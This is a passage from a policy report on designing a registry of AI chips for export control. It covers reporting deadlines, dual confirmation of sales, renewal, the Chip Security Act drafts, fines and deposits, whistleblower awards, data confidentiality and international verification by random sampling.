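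A trial could answer many of these questions. An authority could check several thousand chips at known sites every week for six months, have inspectors secretly move some of them to other cities, and publish how many unmoved chips failed and how many moved chips passed. Some companies might volunteer if taking part made export approval easier. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with customers in Malaysia, told the trade publication CRN that the new US rules were "another hurdle", but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

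## Reporting duties, renewal and incentives

Audits and remote checks find existing errors. Reporting rules affect how many errors arise, because they influence the share of changes that go unreported. But each rule can also cause errors of its own.

| Rule | Error it reduces | Error it may create |
|---|---|---|
| One named filer for each kind of change | Duplicates, and changes that each party left to the other | An omission whenever that filer forgets |
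| Short deadline | Fields that are wrong while a report is on its way | Guesses, and reports of sales that later fall through |
| Confirmation by buyer and seller | Unreported sales and mistyped serial numbers | Transfers that stay pending for months |
| Renewal | Ghost entries whose holders have closed or stopped responding | Unregistered chips, if a missed form deletes the entry of a working chip |
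| Liability for the last confirmed holder | Unreported sales | False reports of destruction, and false confirmations by holders who have lost chips |

### Who files, and by when

Companies can disagree about who has to file even when a rule is only days old. Katten lists monthly reporting under the US rule of November 2026 as a duty of American companies that receive chips in the five high-risk countries. Morrison Foerster assigns the same duty to the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips. If an exporter relied on Katten's summary and its customer on Morrison Foerster's, neither would file. If each relied on the other summary instead, both would file, and BIS might count the same chips twice.

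Even if everyone files, entries are wrong between the change and the report:

entries awaiting a report = changes per year × average delay in years

If 250,000 entries in a registry of a million chips change each year, an average reporting delay of 30 days leaves about 20,500 entries wrong at any time, and a delay of seven days leaves about 4,800. These errors disappear when the reports arrive, but an inspector who visits before then will find a chip missing.

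A one-day deadline for everything would cause other mistakes. A technician who pulls a chip on a Friday night doesn't know whether it is broken, and might guess to meet the deadline. The deadline should depend on the event. A holder could announce the move of a whole rack before it leaves and confirm its arrival within a day. Swaps for spares could be reported in a weekly batch, and destruction once the evidence is ready.

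### Two signatures on a sale

Suppose 100,000 chips change hands in a year, and sellers and buyers each fail to report one transfer in five. If only the seller has to report, the registry misses 20,000 transfers. If both have to and their failures are independent, it misses only those that neither reports:

100,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4,000

Both sides report 64,000 transfers, and only one side reports another 32,000. Those 32,000 create extra work, but the registry has a record of them and can send a reminder to the party that didn't report. The real benefit would be smaller because buyers' and sellers' failures to report are probably related. A buyer who never received the serial numbers from a careless seller can't easily report them.

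Requiring both the seller and the buyer to sign for a delivery doesn't help when both are lying. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, Company-1 would have confirmed every delivery promptly. A buyer in a price dispute might also refuse to confirm a real delivery, so if a delivery is still unconfirmed after two weeks, registry staff should decide from the delivery papers whether it took place.

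### What a lapse should do

Renewal worked poorly for company identifiers where holders lost little by skipping it. But deleting a chip's entry to punish a missed renewal would damage the registry. If the holders of 5 per cent of a million chips missed the date, 50,000 working chips would become unregistered. It would be better to keep the entry and mark it "lapsed". Until the holder renewed, the registry would refuse to record a sale of the chip and the manufacturer would refuse to repair it under warranty.

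At renewal, the registry should ask the holder for a fresh list of serial numbers, generated by the holder's software, and compare it with its own records without showing them to the holder. If the form instead lists 2,000 entries and asks whether they are still correct, a busy clerk will tick "yes". With a fresh list, an operator who had scrapped 20 of those chips and forgotten to report them would submit 1,980 numbers, and staff would know which 20 to ask about. A smuggler can type in the missing numbers, so the registry should also demand signed replies from a random sample of the chips.

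### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest thing to a chip registry law before Congress. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga's House version by 42 votes to 0, as he announced in *UNANIMOUS*. In June, Huizenga offered a revised text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

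Reports from November disagreed about the bill's progress. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) said it was already in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Two days later, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) said the Senate was still considering it. By 4 December the last committee chairman whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the final package, and Eastland's unnamed sources said the text had changed minimally. Congressional leaders had not yet released the package, and Congress still had to pass it. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers circulated revised wording in November, so the final text may differ from the June amendment.

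| Question | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must Commerce keep a record of chips? | No, but it may | No, but it may |
| What would the record include? | Location and current end-user | The same |
| Who must supply information on demand? | Companies with an export licence or other authorisation | Anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer |
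| Must companies report problems? | Yes, promptly, if they have credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Only if Commerce chooses to require it |
| Which checks count? | Location verification | Site audits or inventories, company declarations, delay-based location checks, or others that Commerce accepts |
| When must the checks be in place? | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |

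The amendment would allow Commerce to build a registry but not require it to. Any registry it built would only have to record two of the fields discussed earlier, location and end-user. Commerce could also verify who owns a chip, but the text doesn't require an owner field, a serial number or the date of the last check. The amendment's definition of a covered product includes both chips and computers, so Commerce could keep one entry per server. The registry then wouldn't show when a single module was replaced.

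The wider list of people who must supply information improves on the 2025 bill. A distributor or a data centre's security contractor often knows where chips are when the licence holder doesn't. Lenders, independent repair shops and recyclers aren't clearly on the list, although they may be the last people who know what happened to a chip.

The change to problem reports is harder to judge. Under the 2025 bill, a company would have to report only if it had credible information that something was wrong, and a chip going silent might not qualify. The amendment would let Commerce require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. That would cover silent chips, but only if Commerce adopted the requirement. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says the bill requires chipmakers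 to notify the government of suspected diversion. The 2025 text required this of licence holders, but the June text leaves that decision to Commerce.

The amendment also accepts "attestations", meaning a company's own declarations, not the signed messages that chips produce. A company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary or another company that Commerce considers reliable could periodically declare that all its chips are accounted for. An American company would have to certify continuous, secure control over the chips' operation and over their repair and disposal, which are two common sources of ghost entries. Repairs would count only if the company or its subsidiary did them or directly supervised them, so sending a module to an independent depot could break the condition. A declaration that all chips are accounted for is of little use to a registry unless it includes their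 serial numbers.

Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need only be "periodic", which would let a holder prepare for them. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise and discusses the March committee text, but the June amendment also uses "periodic". The amendment does not prevent Commerce from choosing random dates and giving short notice, so the objection is sound as a warning to whoever writes the regulations.

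Rehman also criticises the long deadlines. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until the end of 2027 to issue its final rule. It could take until the end of 2028 to assess tougher mechanisms and until the end of 2030 to require them, though it could move faster.

The largest gap for a registry is inside the United States. The amendment does not direct Commerce to impose any requirement on chips there, and its record would cover chips that companies had exported or transferred abroad. A smuggler who buys chips in the United States and secretly ships them out does not report the export, so the chips would not enter the record. In one of the cases described earlier, officials seized more than $30 million of chips from warehouses in New Jersey, and an export record would not have listed them.

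Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers couldn't deal with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. A waiver would leave a gap in the registry's history of every affected chip, so Commerce should keep collecting transfer reports even if it waives the technical checks.

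### Fines, deposits and access to new chips

Violations of the amendment would count as violations of the 2018 export-control law. Its long prison sentences suit organised smuggling but not a late form. A fine deters a smuggler only if

fine × chance of having to pay it > profit

Suppose a smuggler makes $30,000 on a chip and has a one in ten chance of being caught. To deter them, the fine would have to exceed $300,000 a chip, more than four times the $68,000 that each chip in the Taiwanese case appears to have cost. A shell company with no money can't pay any fine.

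A deposit avoids that problem because the registry already has the money. The buyer pays it when taking over a chip's entry and gets it back after passing the chip to another registered holder or proving that it was destroyed. At 10 per cent of $68,000, the deposit would be $6,800. That wouldn't stop someone who expected to make $30,000, but it would give an honest operator a good reason to do the paperwork for a dead chip that is worth almost nothing.

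Deposits are expensive, however. An operator with 100,000 chips would have $680 million tied up, which at 8 per cent interest would cost about $54 million a year. The deposit would also have to shrink as the chip aged, because an operator might otherwise shred a working chip worth $60 to recover $6,800.

Barring a company from buying more chips can be a stronger threat than a fine. BIS already uses this threat in the November rule. According to The Vanguard USA, data centres that still serve large Chinese customers without a licence after 90 days face future export restrictions. The threat works well on a cloud company that plans to expand, but poorly on a company set up for a single purchase. Because a ban could ruin an honest company, the authority should reserve it for cases where chips cannot be found, not for late reports.

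Governments can also reward compliance with easier access to chips. The House amendment calls for Commerce to recommend looser export rules for countries if the chips going there have security mechanisms. Katten notes that the November rule abolished an earlier programme of this kind, which gave approved data centres abroad easier access to chips. Regulators could revive the idea by offering faster licences to companies whose registry entries had passed a random audit.

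### Late corrections and whistleblowers

Fines for late reports can discourage operators from correcting the registry. Suppose an operator finds at its yearly stocktake that it never reported 1,000 scrapped chips, and the fine is $1,000 per chip. Correcting the entries would cost it $1 million. If it says nothing, a round of 229 random inspections in a million-chip registry has only about a 20 per cent chance of including at least one of those chips. Even if finding one led to the fine for all 1,000, staying silent would cost the operator about $200,000 on average, so it has a reason to leave the entries wrong.

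The registry should therefore let holders correct late reports without a penalty, as long as they do so before staff ask about the chips or announce an inspection. The exemption should cover only the lateness. A holder who reports that 500 recent chips disappeared last spring should still have to explain where they went, because otherwise a smuggler could use the exemption to clear his record. Holders should also owe less for lost chips if they report the loss promptly. Many will hide a theft if they would owe as much after reporting it within two days as after hiding it for a year.

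Rewards for whistleblowers are better suited to deliberate fraud, because false records usually need several people's help. In the Super Micro case, people had to pack the servers in unmarked boxes and set up the replicas. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill in Congress that isn't among the three chip measures Eastland names in the final defence package, would pay people who report export violations a share of the resulting fines. If a tip had led to a fine of $510 million, the value that prosecutors say was diverted, a 10 per cent award would have been $51 million, which few salespeople or warehouse managers could expect to earn by staying quiet.

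But when an award depends on a fine, the informant receives nothing if the guilty company has no assets or its managers flee abroad. A warehouse worker in Malaysia may also need protection from dismissal that American law can't provide. Large awards would attract false tips as well, and BIS's enforcement staff already have more leads than they can handle. A registry would help them sort tips by letting them check the serial numbers before sending anyone abroad. Awards would also do little about ordinary carelessness, because the award for reporting 20 scrapped chips would be small.

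### Cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's engineers and other representatives privately told him they could do the tracking. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster's account is second-hand and he wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes his account more believable.

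Paperwork alone should be cheap. A report to the US tracking system for radioactive sources takes about seven minutes. At that rate, 250,000 separate chip reports a year would take about 29,000 hours. At $100 an hour, they would cost $2.9 million, or roughly $3 per chip if the registry covered a million chips. Reporting whole racks together would reduce the cost further. Small companies would still pay more per chip, because a firm with 16 chips has to learn the same rules as one with 16,000. Deposits, inspections and equipment would cost far more than the forms.

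### Trade secrets and a map of computing power

If a complete registry leaked, a cloud company's competitors could see how fast it was growing and learn from the user field which AI developer had rented 50,000 chips for its next model. Thieves would learn which small buildings contained millions of dollars of hardware, and a foreign military would have a list of targets. Some of this information is already public. Epoch AI has identified data centres with about 15 per cent of the world's AI chips, and the largest sites are visible in satellite images. A leak would do more damage to small sites and to customers whose names nobody else publishes.

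The House amendment would apply the confidentiality provisions of the 2018 export-control law, which generally keep licensing information from public release. This protects companies from a competitor's request for documents but not from a hacker or a dishonest official. Encrypted entries could give more protection:

1. The holder encrypts an entry with its own key and sends it to the registry with a commitment, like the one Cankaya suggests for TSMC's production record, that would expose any later change.
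2. A sealed device at the registry turns the chip's serial number into a code, using a secret key that never leaves the device. The registry stores the code beside the encrypted entry.
3. If investigators find a serial number in a loan filing, the device produces the same code again and the software finds the matching entry.
4. The holder releases the key for that entry alone, and staff check the contents against the commitment.

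Someone who stole the database would get only codes and unreadable text. Without the sealed device, they couldn't test likely serial numbers to find out which chips were registered. But the registry's staff also couldn't add up the chips of all users with the same parent company, which BIS must do to enforce its 12-million-unit threshold. A bankrupt company might also lose its keys, so independent trustees would need to keep copies.

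Encryption therefore suits a treaty registry better than an export registry, whose staff need to read the fields every day. An export agency could rely more on limiting access. Each official could look up only one chip or company at a time, the system would log every search, and two people would have to approve any download of a whole region's records. The agency could also keep street addresses in a separate database and put only a site code in each registry entry, so that a stolen copy of the registry wouldn't show where the chips are.

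Foreign privacy law is a narrower problem, because serial numbers and company names usually aren't personal data. The names of contact staff and self-employed customers may be personal data, though, and some countries require certain records to stay within their borders. The House amendment directs Commerce to explain how its regulations would work in such countries and to be flexible if their laws require it. For example, a Malaysian registry could keep the customer's name in Malaysia and tell BIS only that the chip is still in Johor and that no Chinese company controls the user. BIS would depend on Malaysia's checks, so it would need the right to re-examine a random sample.

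### Who could run it

Nvidia has the best records of its own chips and the staff to check them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer, who answers to both Huang and the board. Nvidia would be a useful source of data for a registry, but it profits from selling the chips, and it has no authority over Google's or Huawei's chips.

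BIS is the obvious operator of an American export registry, but it would need protection from political and commercial pressure. Lau and colleagues say the New York Times reported that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. An outside inspector general could at least publish the registry's error rate each year, so nobody would have to rely on the department's own account.

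China would never give such a registry the locations of its chips, since BIS exists partly to keep chips from China. The United States would be just as unwilling to send its list to Beijing. A neutral headquarters alone wouldn't solve this, because either government could suspect the other of having spies on the staff. It makes more sense for each country to run its own registry and let the other test it. Under nuclear safeguards, states similarly keep accounts of their material and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks them.

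Each government could store its entries at home, encrypted, and regularly give an international body a cryptographic commitment to the whole list, along with the number of entries. Inspectors would ask governments to reveal only a few hundred entries at a time and would then visit those chips, so the body would not need to know where all of either country's computing power is.

Neither government should be able to influence which entries the inspectors choose. Suppose China's registry has 1,000,000 entries. Each side picks a secret number and publishes its hash, and only then do both reveal their numbers. If a and b are the two numbers and E is the number of entries, the inspectors open the entry whose number is

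(a + b) mod E

where "mod" means the remainder after division. If the Americans chose 734,218 and the Chinese 581,904, the sum would be 1,316,122 and the inspectors would open entry 316,122. The hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. Real numbers would have to be much longer, because anyone can hash a million short ones and look for a match. The side that reveals last could still refuse if it disliked the result, so the treaty should count a refusal as a failed inspection.

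When a chip crosses the border, both registries would have to record the transfer, as buyer and seller do in a domestic sale. The international body could compare the two records without reading the rest of either registry.

Checking a sample of registry entries cannot reveal a secret Chinese production run or an American military data centre that is missing from the registry. The international body would therefore also need production records and the right to demand visits to undeclared sites. Governments would probably resist those powers more than the registry itself, because an inspector looking for hidden chips in a military building might see other things there.
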